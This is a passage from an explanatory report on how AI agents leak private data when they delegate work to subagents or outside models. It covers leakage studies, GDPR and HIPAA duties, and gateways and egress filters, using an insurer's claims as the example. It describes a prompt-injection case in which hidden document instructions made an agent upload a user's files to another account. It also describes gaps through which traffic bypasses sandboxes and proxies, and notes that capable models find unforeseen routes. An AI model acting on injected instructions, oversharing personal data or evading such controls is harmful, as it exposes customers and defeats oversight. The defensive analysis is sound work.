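The ranges cover different arrangements of the agents. GPT-5-mini leaked far more often than Llama 3.3 70B, an older model also tested in AgentLeak, so newer models do not always leak less. But the researchers did not extend the permissions when they added agents, so every new agent counts as unauthorised, even one whose job might give it a reason to see the data. The objection to AgentLeak also applies here, in a milder form.

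The toolkit mattered even more than the model. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran Qwen with the same prompts in eight agent toolkits, the leakage rate ranged from 0.29% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.38% in AutoGen. (These rates appear to count individual messages and tool calls, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates per task.) How a toolkit passes information between agents may explain part of the variation. AutoGen's agents send each other messages, so a detail survives only if each agent repeats it. In a hierarchy of seven agents, a private value reached a new agent in 34.0% of runs if that agent was in direct contact with the one that first had the data, but in only 2.8% if there was an intermediary. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, and an intermediary made little difference there (55.9% against 60.3%).

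Leakage also varied by the type of information. Gemini forwarded ID numbers, dates of birth and other structured identifiers in at most 3.7% of cases, but it forwarded information in narrative form much more often, including internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal history in 63.6%. This matters more for the insurer than the average does, because the most sensitive parts of a medical report are written in prose.

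*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in current frontier models, though it tested what agents send to outside recipients, such as a hiring manager who should not see a background check. Across 936 tasks in email, calendars and other applications, agents disclosed credit-card details 17.1% of the time on average and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's toolkit. The researchers worded the instructions to tempt agents into saying too much, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents, so an ordinary office would probably see lower rates.

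Google's toolkit had the lowest leakage in one study and, with a newer Gemini model, the highest in the other. The studies measured different things, so the results don't conflict, but an insurer that chose its toolkit from either table could see much more leakage than it expected. Neither study shows how much data Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 puts in a message to a subagent, but the evidence makes it unlikely that the problem disappeared after the 2024 models.

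### Harmless facts that add up

Each of these tests checks whether a particular private fact got through, but a delegate can also work out something sensitive from facts that look harmless one at a time. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing an employee's expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact who recruits for a competitor and a search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

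The researchers wrote 1,000 tasks in which a model could draw a sensitive conclusion from the sources but didn't need to, and tested six models, including GPT-5.4. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. This disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion rested on two sources to 93.4% when it rested on five. The test used single agents and covered only their final answers.

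Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same thing between agents. They checked 179,098 cases in which a private value might have been recoverable from messages that did not state it, reviewed every apparent hit by hand, and confirmed no recoveries. The most likely reason for the different results is the choice of tasks. Qiao and colleagues planted clues that could be combined, whereas the AgentLeak tasks use private values such as account numbers, which nobody can infer from unrelated details. A medical claim seems closer to Qiao and colleagues' tasks, because a list of drugs, a hospital department and a length of stay can reveal a diagnosis that the message leaves out. Removing fields from the message won't prevent that if the delegate needs the fields that reveal the diagnosis.

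Access controls don't fully solve the problem either. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) found that an outsider could get four of the five models tested to leak restricted data through their delegates, even though the system enforced each user's access rights.

### A shorter message for the insurer

Left to itself, the claims agent might write a message like this to the subagent that summarises medical reports:

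> Please summarise the medical report for Jana Weber, born 4 March 1979, policy 4471-208, who was in hospital from 3 to 9 June. She also claimed for depression treatment in 2023 and wants payment to her new bank account. We think the hospital may have overcharged. The report, the bill and her letters are in the claim folder.

The subagent needs very little of this. Its job is to tell an assessor what happened in hospital, so the message could say:

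> Summarise the attached extract from a hospital report for a claims assessor. Give the reason for admission, the diagnosis, each procedure with its date, any complications, and the dates of admission and discharge. Say whether the report mentions earlier treatment for the same condition. If the extract leaves any of this unclear, list what is missing.

The name, policy number and bank details are gone. The harness tracks which claim it is working on, so it can match the summary to that claim when the subagent finishes. The question about earlier treatment stays because the policy may exclude existing conditions. A person at the insurer should make this sort of decision once, for all claims, instead of leaving it to the model each time.

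The files a subagent receives or can open matter as much as the wording of the message. The first message points to a folder, and a subagent with permission to open it can also read the letters and the bill. The second should come with a copy of only the relevant pages, with the patient's name and address removed from the header, and the subagent should have no access to the folder. Even then, the subagent receives health data, and someone who knew the hospital and the dates might identify the patient.

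The new message ends with a request that the subagent list what is missing, so that it has less reason to come back with questions. In the scripted conversations that Ogundoyin and Ikram used, the private value was disclosed in 25.9% of turns that asked an agent to confirm something, and in no more than 2.7% of any other kind of turn.

The insurer can draw up a grid like the one in *ToolPrivacyBench* for all three of its delegates. One plausible version is:

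| Information | Medical summary | Billing script | Outside fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, treatment, complications | Yes | No | Only to compare treatment with charges |
| Dates of stay | Yes | Invented dates will do | Yes |
| Itemised charges | No | Column names and invented figures | Yes |
| Policy limits | No | Yes | No |
| Name and date of birth | No | No | Only to match claims at other insurers |
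| Bank account | No | No | Only to spot accounts that recur |

The billing script is the easiest to fix because a model can write a program to check bills without seeing a real one. The insurer can then run the program on its own machines. The fraud check is harder because the details that identify a customer may be the ones that reveal fraud.

Telling the claims agent to respect privacy is unlikely to be enough. In one part of the AgentLeak study, such an instruction cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19% of runs, but leaks in the internal channels fell only from 31% to 29%. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but they still sometimes leak sensitive information or leave out something the task needs. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with a privacy instruction, leaked sensitive information in 14.5% of its responses, and that only 70.7% of responses avoided both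 mistakes. *MNC* (2026) adds that instructions and redaction are unreliable when a summary reveals the secret indirectly.

It is safer for the harness to fill in a form from the claim record, with the wording and fields set in advance, and for the model to decide only when to send it. This works well for a routine job like the medical summary, but less well for an unusual claim, where the useful detail may be one that nobody thought to put on the form. When El Yagoubi and colleagues removed unnecessary fields from internal messages in 120 tasks, leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate set of 50 tasks, banning agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other reduced completion to between 35% and 65%.

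A loss of five points may be too much when it could mean wrongly refusing a hospital claim, so the insurer should measure its own loss. It can run the claims agent on invented claims with a unique marker in every field, record each message and each file that a delegate opens, and count the markers that arrive where the grid doesn't allow them. It should also have an assessor check the summaries for missing complications. A single run will understate how often data leaks. When Guo and colleagues gave agents the same task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

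## What do data laws and contracts require when another model receives the data?

Even the shortened request for a medical summary includes a diagnosis and the dates of a hospital stay, so data protection law applies to it. The legal requirements depend mainly on which company receives the data, and only indirectly on which model reads it. If Anthropic moves a subagent from Haiku to Opus on its own machines, no new company receives the data, and the insurer's contract with Anthropic still covers the work. The insurer does need a contract with Amazon if it keeps Haiku but starts buying it through Amazon Bedrock. An organisation therefore needs a list of approved companies as well as a model allowlist.

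### Processors and subprocessors under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. The *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. A *subprocessor* is another company that the processor engages for part of that work. The insurer is the controller of the personal data in its claims. If it bought Claude directly, Anthropic would be its processor, and a cloud company whose machines Anthropic rented for the job would be a subprocessor.

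Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it needs a written contract with each. The contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, protect the data, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages a subprocessor. It must impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor, and it remains liable to the controller if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

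The authorisation can be specific, for a named company, or general, in which case the processor announces changes and the controller may object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains how this works in long chains of processors in its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). If a controller doesn't answer a request for specific authorisation in time, the processor must treat that as a refusal. Under a general authorisation, silence normally counts as approval, so an insurer that ignores its provider's notices can end up with a new subprocessor without realising it.

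The EDPB also expects controllers to have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor available at all times, however long the chain or low the risk. One reason is that customers can ask who received their data. In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are generally entitled to know the recipients' actual identity. If Jana Weber asked who had received her hospital report, "AI providers" would not normally be an adequate answer.

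Controllers can rely on what their processor tells them instead of reading every contract in the chain, but they have to check more thoroughly when the risk is high, as it often is with health data. They make the final decision on each subprocessor, and the EDPB does not accept practical difficulty as an excuse. This is hard for a small insurer dealing with a very large provider, whose standard terms often leave a customer who objects with little choice but to cancel.

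In Germany, section 203 of the Criminal Code also makes it an offence for staff of private health, accident and life insurers to reveal customers' secrets without authority. They may share what is necessary with outside service providers, but must first bind those providers to secrecy. A standard data processing agreement might not include this secrecy commitment.

### Minimisation and transfers abroad

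Articles 5 and 25 of the GDPR apply even if no other company receives the data. Article 5 limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and Article 25 requires controllers to make that limit the default, including for who can access the data. Sharing personal data needlessly between two agents at the same provider can therefore break the law. A subagent that can open the whole claim folder by default is hard to justify under Article 25.

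Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026). The agent could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. A human doing the job would face the same choice. The AEPD's general advice is to work out the legal position as if no AI were involved, then account for any extra processing the agent causes.

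Chapter V of the GDPR adds conditions when personal data leaves the European Economic Area. The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission recognises another country's protection as good enough. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Without an adequacy decision, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses and have to assess whether the destination country's law would undermine them.

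The EDPB may treat remote access as a data transfer even if no one moves a file, for example when a subprocessor's engineers in another country can open claims stored in Frankfurt. Remote access from China was central to the €530 million fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on TikTok in 2025. Before a processor engages such a subprocessor, the controller should have a map of which data will go where and why. The controller and the processor can both be liable for an unlawful transfer, even if the controller never sent any data. If an agent would cause transfers without the required safeguards, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing a different one.

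### Two American rules

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most American health insurers and healthcare providers, but not a German insurer selling policies in Germany. If the insurer had an American subsidiary that sold health insurance, the subsidiary would need a business associate agreement with any outside company before that company handled identifiable health information on its behalf. HIPAA calls such a company a *business associate*. The US health department applies this even to a cloud host that stores only encrypted records and has no key. A business associate that gives some of the work to a subcontractor must sign a similar agreement with it, and so must any subcontractor that passes the work on.

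Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA does not require the insurer to approve each subcontractor or know its name. The subsidiary could comply without learning which company's model had read a medical report, unless it negotiated for that information.

HIPAA's *minimum necessary* rule resembles the GDPR's minimisation principle but has broader exceptions. It does not apply when one healthcare provider sends information to another for treatment, or when the patient has authorised the disclosure. A hospital's agent could therefore send a specialist's agent far more than the specialist needed without breaking this rule. Claims handling counts as payment, so the rule would apply to the subsidiary, which could not disclose an entire medical record without a specific justification.

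HIPAA requires standing procedures that limit the information shared in routine disclosures, and it requires individual review of other disclosures. A form with fixed fields fits the routine category well. A message that a model words differently each time is harder to classify, because the content varies even though the purpose is routine.

HIPAA stops applying to data once it is properly de-identified, but that takes more than removing a name. One of the two accepted methods requires removing all dates about the patient that are more precise than a year. The shortened request for a medical summary relies on the admission and discharge dates, so the extract sent with it would not meet this requirement. The other method requires a qualified expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small.

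The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, a national security measure, took effect on 8 April 2025, with further compliance duties from 6 October. It limits deals that give China, Russia and four other "countries of concern", or people and companies with specified ties to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. A company based anywhere can be covered if owners from those countries hold at least half of it. The rule forbids selling bulk data to such a company but allows buying a service from it, such as AI processing, if the buyer meets federal security requirements. An exemption for ordinary financial services extends to some insurance business, so the subsidiary would have to check whether the exemption applied.

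For health data, the threshold is more than 10,000 Americans in 12 months, counted across all dealings between the same two parties. If the subsidiary's agent sent a covered supplier the claims of about 40 different people each working day, it would reach the threshold in roughly a year, although no single message would look like bulk data. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, so records with names removed could fall outside HIPAA and still be subject to it.

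### Storage, access and the model's developer

People often object to "sending data to a Chinese AI" without distinguishing between where the data is stored, who can gain access to it, and who developed the model. The answers can differ:

| Arrangement | Data stored in | Who can gain access | Model developed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | China | DeepSeek and its service providers | China |
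| DeepSeek's open-weight model on an American host's servers | United States | The host and its subcontractors | China |
| American model on a Chinese-owned host's servers in Virginia | United States | The host and possibly its owner | United States |
| American model on servers in Frankfurt, with support staff in India | Germany | The host, including its staff in India | United States |

An open-weight model can run without a connection to its developer. An American host can therefore run a Chinese model without giving anyone in China access to the prompts, and the Justice Department's rule would not apply just because the model is Chinese. In the third arrangement, the rule could apply even though the servers and the model are both American.

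The second arrangement is only as safe as the host and the surrounding software. The host might use a subcontractor in China, or the harness might give the model a tool that can send data anywhere. Even with a trusted host, some organisations will object to the developer, because training can leave biases or hidden behaviour in a model, and changing the host won't remove them. This risk is a reason to test or avoid the model, but it is separate from data access.

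Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that South Korea's privacy regulator found DeepSeek's app had sent users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance. Data went to at least three companies in China and one in the United States. *Privacy violations*, from the digital rights project CADE, adds that users had not clearly consented and that the privacy policy at the South Korean launch did not mention the transfers.

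DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, and that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The regulator answered that these purposes did not require sending entire prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April 2025. The regulator estimated that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users, but this looks like 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count each person once for every day they used the app.

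Volcano was a cloud service, not a second model, and the case arose under Korean law. But an insurer that delegates work to another model could make the same two mistakes, failing to disclose a recipient and sending a whole document when part of it would be enough. The finding concerned DeepSeek's own service, so it is not evidence that the company's open-weight models send data to China when someone else runs them.

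### Data that arrives without its conditions

CADE reports that the South Korean regulator also told DeepSeek to have the prompts already sent to Volcano destroyed. Once another company has the data, the sender depends on that company to delete it. Reid and colleagues describe a *data obligation failure*, in which an agent leaks data to another organisation without the permissions and duties attached to it, such as the limits of a customer's consent or a promise of confidentiality. The organisation that the data came from can't undo the disclosure or control what the recipient's agent does next.

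Suppose the claims agent mentions Jana Weber's depression treatment in its message to the fraud supplier. The insurer's records may restrict that information to staff handling her earlier claim, but the supplier's agent receives it with no sign of the restriction and could store it or pass it to another model. A contract would give the insurer a right to demand deletion, but that right is of little use if nobody notices the leak.

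Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a separate context for each outside agent, so that material gathered for one cannot be included in a message to another. They also describe a system where the agent sees only placeholders, such as a customer number in place of a name, and separate software fills in the real values that the recipient is allowed to receive. This should work well for names, account numbers and other fixed fields. It would do less for a diagnosis described in a doctor's letter, which is where models seem to leak most. Some of their other measures, including a joint map of data flows and an agreed plan for responding to a leak, need the supplier's cooperation.

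### Documents for the insurer's three delegations

The insurer's three delegations need different paperwork:

| Delegation | Under the GDPR | Under HIPAA, for the American subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Medical summary by the approved provider | Existing processing agreement, with a current subprocessor list and a secrecy undertaking | Business associate agreement with the provider |
| Billing script written from invented figures | None for customer data | None |
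| Outside fraud check | Processing agreement naming the supplier's model provider as a subprocessor, or a data-sharing agreement if the supplier is a controller | Business associate agreement with the supplier, which needs its own with the model provider |

The medical summary needs no new contract as long as the same company does the work, but the insurer should still check that its agreement covers health data and any other host that a fallback might use. The billing script needs no new contract either, because the cheaper model never sees a customer's data. The AEPD considers that a service has no role under data protection law if it receives no personal data and doesn't link the request to a user. This is a strong practical reason to use invented figures.

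The fraud check is more complicated because the supplier's role depends on how it uses the data. An outside service that receives personal data for the insurer's purposes is normally a processor. In the AEPD's example of a health facility whose agent sends treatment data to an insurer, however, both organisations are controllers because each uses the data for its own purposes. A fraud supplier that only checks the insurer's claims is probably a processor. If it keeps the claims to build a product for other insurers, it is probably a controller for that use. The insurer would then need both a legal basis for the disclosure and an exception that permits the use of health data, and a processing agreement would not provide either.

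Training on customer data raises the same problem. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages reached through agents (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*). It also told companies that they may not train on health and other specially protected data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. The insurer's contracts should explicitly forbid the supplier, and every company the supplier uses, from training on customer data.

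Delegation can also mean updating other documents. The insurer's privacy notice has to cover new recipients, and its internal record of processing has to include new categories of recipient and transfers abroad. If the insurer has already assessed the risks its claims system poses to customers, the AEPD recommends reviewing that assessment when agents take over part of the work.

### When the agent chooses the recipient

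All this paperwork depends on someone at the insurer knowing the recipient in advance. But an agent could find a new fraud-checking service during a task, read its agent card and send it a claim within seconds. The insurer would remain responsible for the disclosure, though it is less clear whether the insurer could lawfully authorise such a recipient at all.

The EDPB's opinion makes this difficult because it treats the choice of recipients as the controller's decision. A general authorisation comes with a list of companies and time to object to changes, and an instruction to use "any suitable fraud-checking agent" provides neither. The insurer could argue that it made the decision by setting strict criteria, such as certification and servers in the EU, which the agent merely applied. That argument would probably fail for a subprocessor, because the opinion calls for the recipient's name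 before the processing starts, and a log could supply it only afterwards. The opinion does not settle every case, because it leaves aside which parties are controllers and which are processors.

Responsibility also depends on whose agent chose the recipient. If the insurer's agent picks a new processor, the insurer needs a contract with that company. If the supplier's agent passes the claim on, the supplier needs the insurer's authorisation. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's liabilities.

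It is also uncertain whether an agent can make the necessary contract. The AEPD warns that an agent might enter into contracts or give consent on someone's behalf by mistake or because of an attack. Article 28 allows electronic contracts, so a court might accept one that an agent made by agreeing to a supplier's standard terms. The contract would still not satisfy the separate duty to check the supplier's guarantees, unless the insurer had arranged for someone or something to check them first.

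Regulators are still working on these questions. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, lists the division of controller and processor roles among the new risks of agents, but it holds organisations responsible for the agents they use. One of its officials said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" in Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO sought evidence until 20 November 2026 to inform a statutory code, on subjects including who counts as the controller, according to Rijo (2026), *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. A week before that deadline, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is also still assessing issues other than training that agents raise.

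The insurer can act before it has an answer by keeping a catalogue of approved services, as the AEPD recommends, with the versions of any models they include. The catalogue can serve as an allowlist for each kind of work. The claims agent could then choose a fraud checker during a task, but only from companies the insurer had already vetted and signed contracts with.

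## What can a gateway or network filter see and stop?

A catalogue of approved services protects customers only if the claims agent cannot send a claim anywhere else. The insurer could include the catalogue in the agent's instructions, but a model can fail to follow instructions. A check outside the model is more reliable because it inspects each outgoing request and blocks any that breaks a rule. A gateway checks requests to models, and a network filter checks traffic in general.

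### How a checkpoint reads an encrypted request

When the claims agent passes the extract from Jana Weber's hospital report to a subagent, the harness encrypts and sends a request containing the model's name, the subagent's instructions and the extract. Equipment along the route can normally detect the request's destination host and approximate size, but can't read the model's name or the diagnosis. A gateway or filter can read those only if it is one end of the encrypted connection.

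With a gateway, the insurer arranges this by setting the harness to send requests to the gateway's address instead of the provider's. Anthropic describes the path for Claude Code, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The harness encrypts the request for the gateway and attaches a credential that identifies the employee.
2. The gateway decrypts the request and checks the credential.
3. It reads the model's name and anything else its rules cover, then blocks the request, forwards it or redirects it.
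4. If it forwards the request, it attaches the insurer's own key for the provider, which the employee's machine never holds, and encrypts the request again.
5. The answer comes back the same way, and the gateway logs the exchange.

An inspecting proxy can read traffic addressed to another server. When a program opens a connection to the provider, the proxy answers with a certificate signed by the insurer's own certificate authority. If the program trusts that authority, the proxy can read the request and then open a second encrypted connection to the real provider. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts such proxies once the insurer has installed its certificate in the operating system. Cato Networks, which sells traffic inspection, warns that some developer tools reject the certificate even when the operating system trusts it. This usually shows up as a failed request, and the insurer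 may then be tempted to exempt the tool from inspection.

Gateways differ in what they record. Anthropic released its own, the Claude apps gateway, in summer 2026, and InfoQ's *AWS Ships Claude Apps Gateway as Self-Hosted Control Plane for Claude Code* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google also published instructions for running it. It returns an error when someone requests a model that their group may not use, and it can switch to another provider or region without developers noticing. It records the employee, the model, the number of tokens and the provider that served the request, but Anthropic says it does not log or store the text of prompts or answers. This avoids storing medical details in another database, but it also means that the insurer could not use the log to find out whether a delegation message had mentioned Jana Weber's depression treatment. Other gateways can log the full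 text or search it for sensitive data, though the accuracy of these searches varies, as the next section explains.

### Four places to intercept

The insurer can put a checkpoint in the harness, on the device, at the edge of its network or at the provider. Each location exposes different information about a delegation.

| Place | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The subagent, its model and its message, before encryption | Connections made by programs that the agent starts |
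| On the device | Connections from the agent's commands, often only the host name | Tools that run outside the sandbox, and content unless it decrypts |
| At the network edge | Traffic from every program on the network, with content if it decrypts | Agents running elsewhere, and calls inside a vendor's service |
| At the provider | Every request to that provider, and the model that answered | Requests to other companies |

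The harness is the easiest place to enforce a rule such as "the summarising subagent may use only Haiku", because it starts each subagent and can identify which one it is. But it controls only the actions it carries out itself, not what a shell command does once it is running. Anthropic's guide for administrators addresses this gap with an *egress allowlist*, a rule that lets a machine or program connect only to listed outside addresses. The operating system has to enforce this rule.

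Claude Code includes a sandbox that filters network traffic on the device. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system forces shell commands to connect through a proxy outside the sandbox, and any program a command starts inherits the same limits. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. Built-in file tools and MCP servers run outside it, as Anthropic notes, so an MCP server on the same machine could pass a claim to another company's model without going through the filter.

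The sandbox's defaults also leave gaps. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside with the user's permission. It also prompts the user to allow requests to new addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so a rule that relies on users to refuse is weak. Administrators can change all three defaults and should do so for unattended agents.

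A stronger arrangement puts the whole agent inside the boundary. Docker's sandbox runs the agent in a small virtual machine, sends all its outside traffic through one proxy, and blocks other kinds of connection. But Anthropic found that the virtual machine containing Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their laptops. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards but cannot watch the agent in real time.

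A gateway or filter at the network edge covers every program in the building, whoever wrote it. It misses Claude Code's cloud sessions, which reach the internet from Anthropic's machines, and the fraud supplier's own requests. Even for local traffic, the gateway's sign-in token identifies the employee, not the program, and any program can label its requests as coming from Claude Code.

Some delegation happens entirely inside a vendor's service, like the advisor calls described earlier. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) gives another example from Anthropic's documentation. Managed Agents is a platform for agents that work unattended, and since November 2026 some customers can run its server and database themselves. When the server uses Anthropic's own API, it turns on the safety-check fallback by default. A switch to another Claude model appears in the session record but is not otherwise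 reported. The customer's firewall can detect only traffic to an approved provider, so it cannot block a switch that happens on the provider's machines. To prevent one, the customer has to turn the fallback off in the server's settings.

The provider can see such a switch, but Anthropic says a request from Cowork looks the same to its servers as one from any other program. Anthropic therefore could not tell from the request alone whether the insurer's agent had sent a claim under the insurer's instructions or someone else's.

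### Every route has to pass the checkpoint

Security engineers call a checkpoint that enforces a policy a *reference monitor*, a term that *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces to work by Anderson in 1972. The monitor must intercept every event the policy covers, which is called *complete mediation*, and it must be impossible to tamper with. For the insurer, complete mediation means that every route by which a claim could leave has to pass through a checkpoint that applies the rule, because even a perfect gateway cannot control a request that bypasses it.

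Installing a gateway does not block other routes to a model. Anthropic's deployment guide says that its gateway "doesn't enforce that the only route to a model goes through it", and that an employee with a personal key can still call the provider directly. Anthropic leaves blocking that path to the customer's network policy. Anthropic's *Network proxy* says the same of proxies: "A proxy setting is routing, not enforcement." The firewall has to block any connection that doesn't come from the gateway or proxy.

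A firewall that allows only listed addresses is safer than one that blocks only the addresses of known AI companies. Blocking Anthropic's address would stop an employee from bypassing the gateway to reach Claude, but it would not stop a script from sending a file to a provider the administrator had not thought to block. It would also break a safety check in Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which uses Anthropic's servers to check whether a site is safe before visiting it. The administrator would have to turn the check off to keep the tool working.

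Without such a firewall, traffic can bypass an organisation's controls unnoticed. If an organisation gives Claude Desktop a fixed proxy and the proxy goes down, requests fail. But if it supplies a script that chooses among proxies, and the app cannot download the script, the app connects directly. On Linux, commands in Cowork's sandboxed shell never receive the proxy setting. Background agents in Claude Code can miss a proxy that a user sets in a terminal, because they run under a shared process that inherits its settings from whichever terminal started it first. With the Claude apps gateway, agents on machines that run only Claude Desktop work without their egress allowlist, and without warning, unless an administrator adds one setting to those machines. With a firewall that refuses direct connections, each of these faults would produce an error message.

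Anthropic's gateway is also difficult for the insurer's claims agent to use, because signing in always requires a person with a browser. For unattended jobs, Anthropic tells customers to connect directly to the provider. An agent built on Claude Code's developer kit can use the gateway if an employee has signed in on the same machine, but then a production system depends on that person's login. The insurer would do better to put a different gateway behind the same firewall, one that accepts credentials for software.

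### One approved address, many recipients

An egress allowlist permits traffic by host, but one host can serve many models. OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock each offer models from several developers, so a filter that checks only the host name can restrict which companies receive the traffic but not which models the agent uses. Restricting the models requires decrypting the request and reading the model's name.

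The same address can also serve many customers. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's address because the product cannot work without it. An outsider reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain amounts to allowing every function it offers, and added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

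A gateway could give the insurer similar protection. If the gateway is the only route to a model and always attaches the insurer's key, an agent cannot use someone else's key to send a claim to another account. Other broad entries on the list remain risky because anyone can publish on a site such as GitHub. A program may also be able to disguise its real destination from a filter that trusts the host name the program supplies. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy where that risk is unacceptable, and warns that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

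NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers egress controls mandatory for agents. These controls suit the claims agent unusually well because its work is always the same. Its server needs to reach the gateway, the insurer's own claims system and the fraud supplier, and probably little else. A programmer's agent may need documentation sites, code repositories and software libraries, and each additional site it is allowed to reach is another place it could send data.

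### What a checkpoint can guarantee in principle

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run a borrowed program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. He observed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, whereas a leak usually leaves none. Similarly, the insurer's assessor may notice a poor summary of Jana Weber's stay, but would not notice an extra paragraph in a message to the supplier.

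Lampson's simplest solution, total isolation, forbids the borrowed program to call any other program, which is impractical because a program needs the operating system to do almost anything. A weaker rule, called transitivity, lets the borrowed program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined as well. The insurer can apply that rule to a subagent on its own server by putting it behind the same firewall as its parent. The insurer cannot confine the supplier's agent, so it has to limit what it sends and trust the supplier, backed by whatever assurance a contract gives.

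Lampson lists three ways data can escape confinement. A program can write it to storage that someone else can read. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, whose amounts could encode a few bits of information. Or it can use a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed. Closing covert channels may mean deliberately slowing the program down. For the insurer, the legitimate channels are more urgent because a delegation message can carry pages of text. Guarding against timing signals makes little sense while the agent can write that message freely.

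Lampson proposes *masking* such channels, which means that the caller, not the confined program, determines what goes into them. The fixed form suggested earlier for the medical summary works this way.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a system run and stopping it before a forbidden step. The analysis covers firewalls, and it applies equally to gateways. Write *s* for one run of the system and *p(s)* for the statement that the run is acceptable. An enforceable rule has to meet three conditions:

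- The system obeys the rule exactly when *p(s)* is true of every possible run, with each run judged by itself.
- If a run has already broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this sort are called *safety properties*. "No request to an unlisted host" is one because a monitor can check it from the current run alone, and a forbidden request happens at a definite step and cannot be undone. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file yet. Monitors for such rules can also be combined, so if the harness enforces a model allowlist and the firewall enforces an egress allowlist, the system obeys both.

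A monitor that reads each message can't reliably enforce the rule "Nothing about Jana Weber's depression reaches the supplier." Suppose the claims agent requests an extended check when a customer has claimed for psychiatric treatment, and a standard check otherwise. Its message about Weber says "extended check" and gives the dates and charges. The message doesn't mention depression, but it still reveals something because the agent would have written "standard check" if her history had been different. To find the leak, someone would have to check whether the supplier receives the same message for two claims that differ only in psychiatric history.

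Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called rules like this *hyperproperties*, which are true or false of a whole set of runs rather than a single run. No monitor that judges one run at a time can enforce this rule exactly.

Blocking messages can itself leak information. Removing some of a system's possible runs never makes it break a safety property, but it can make it break a rule about information flow. For example, if the gateway blocked messages only for customers with a psychiatric history, a supplier that expected a message for every claim could identify those customers from the missing messages.

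A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to send anything to the supplier once the agent has opened a customer's claims history. That would keep the history secret, but it would also block a harmless list of hospital charges for a customer who had never seen a psychiatrist. The strictest rule, allowing no messages at all, would be perfectly secure but useless. A later section covers labels that travel with data, which attempt to prevent such leaks while blocking fewer harmless messages.

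For the fraud check, the insurer can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software, with no access to claims history, select the claims to check and fill in the supplier's form. Then neither the wording nor the choice of claims depends on who has been treated for depression. The insurer might catch less fraud this way, since there may have been a good reason for the model to single out a claim.

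### A test of a checkpoint at the tools

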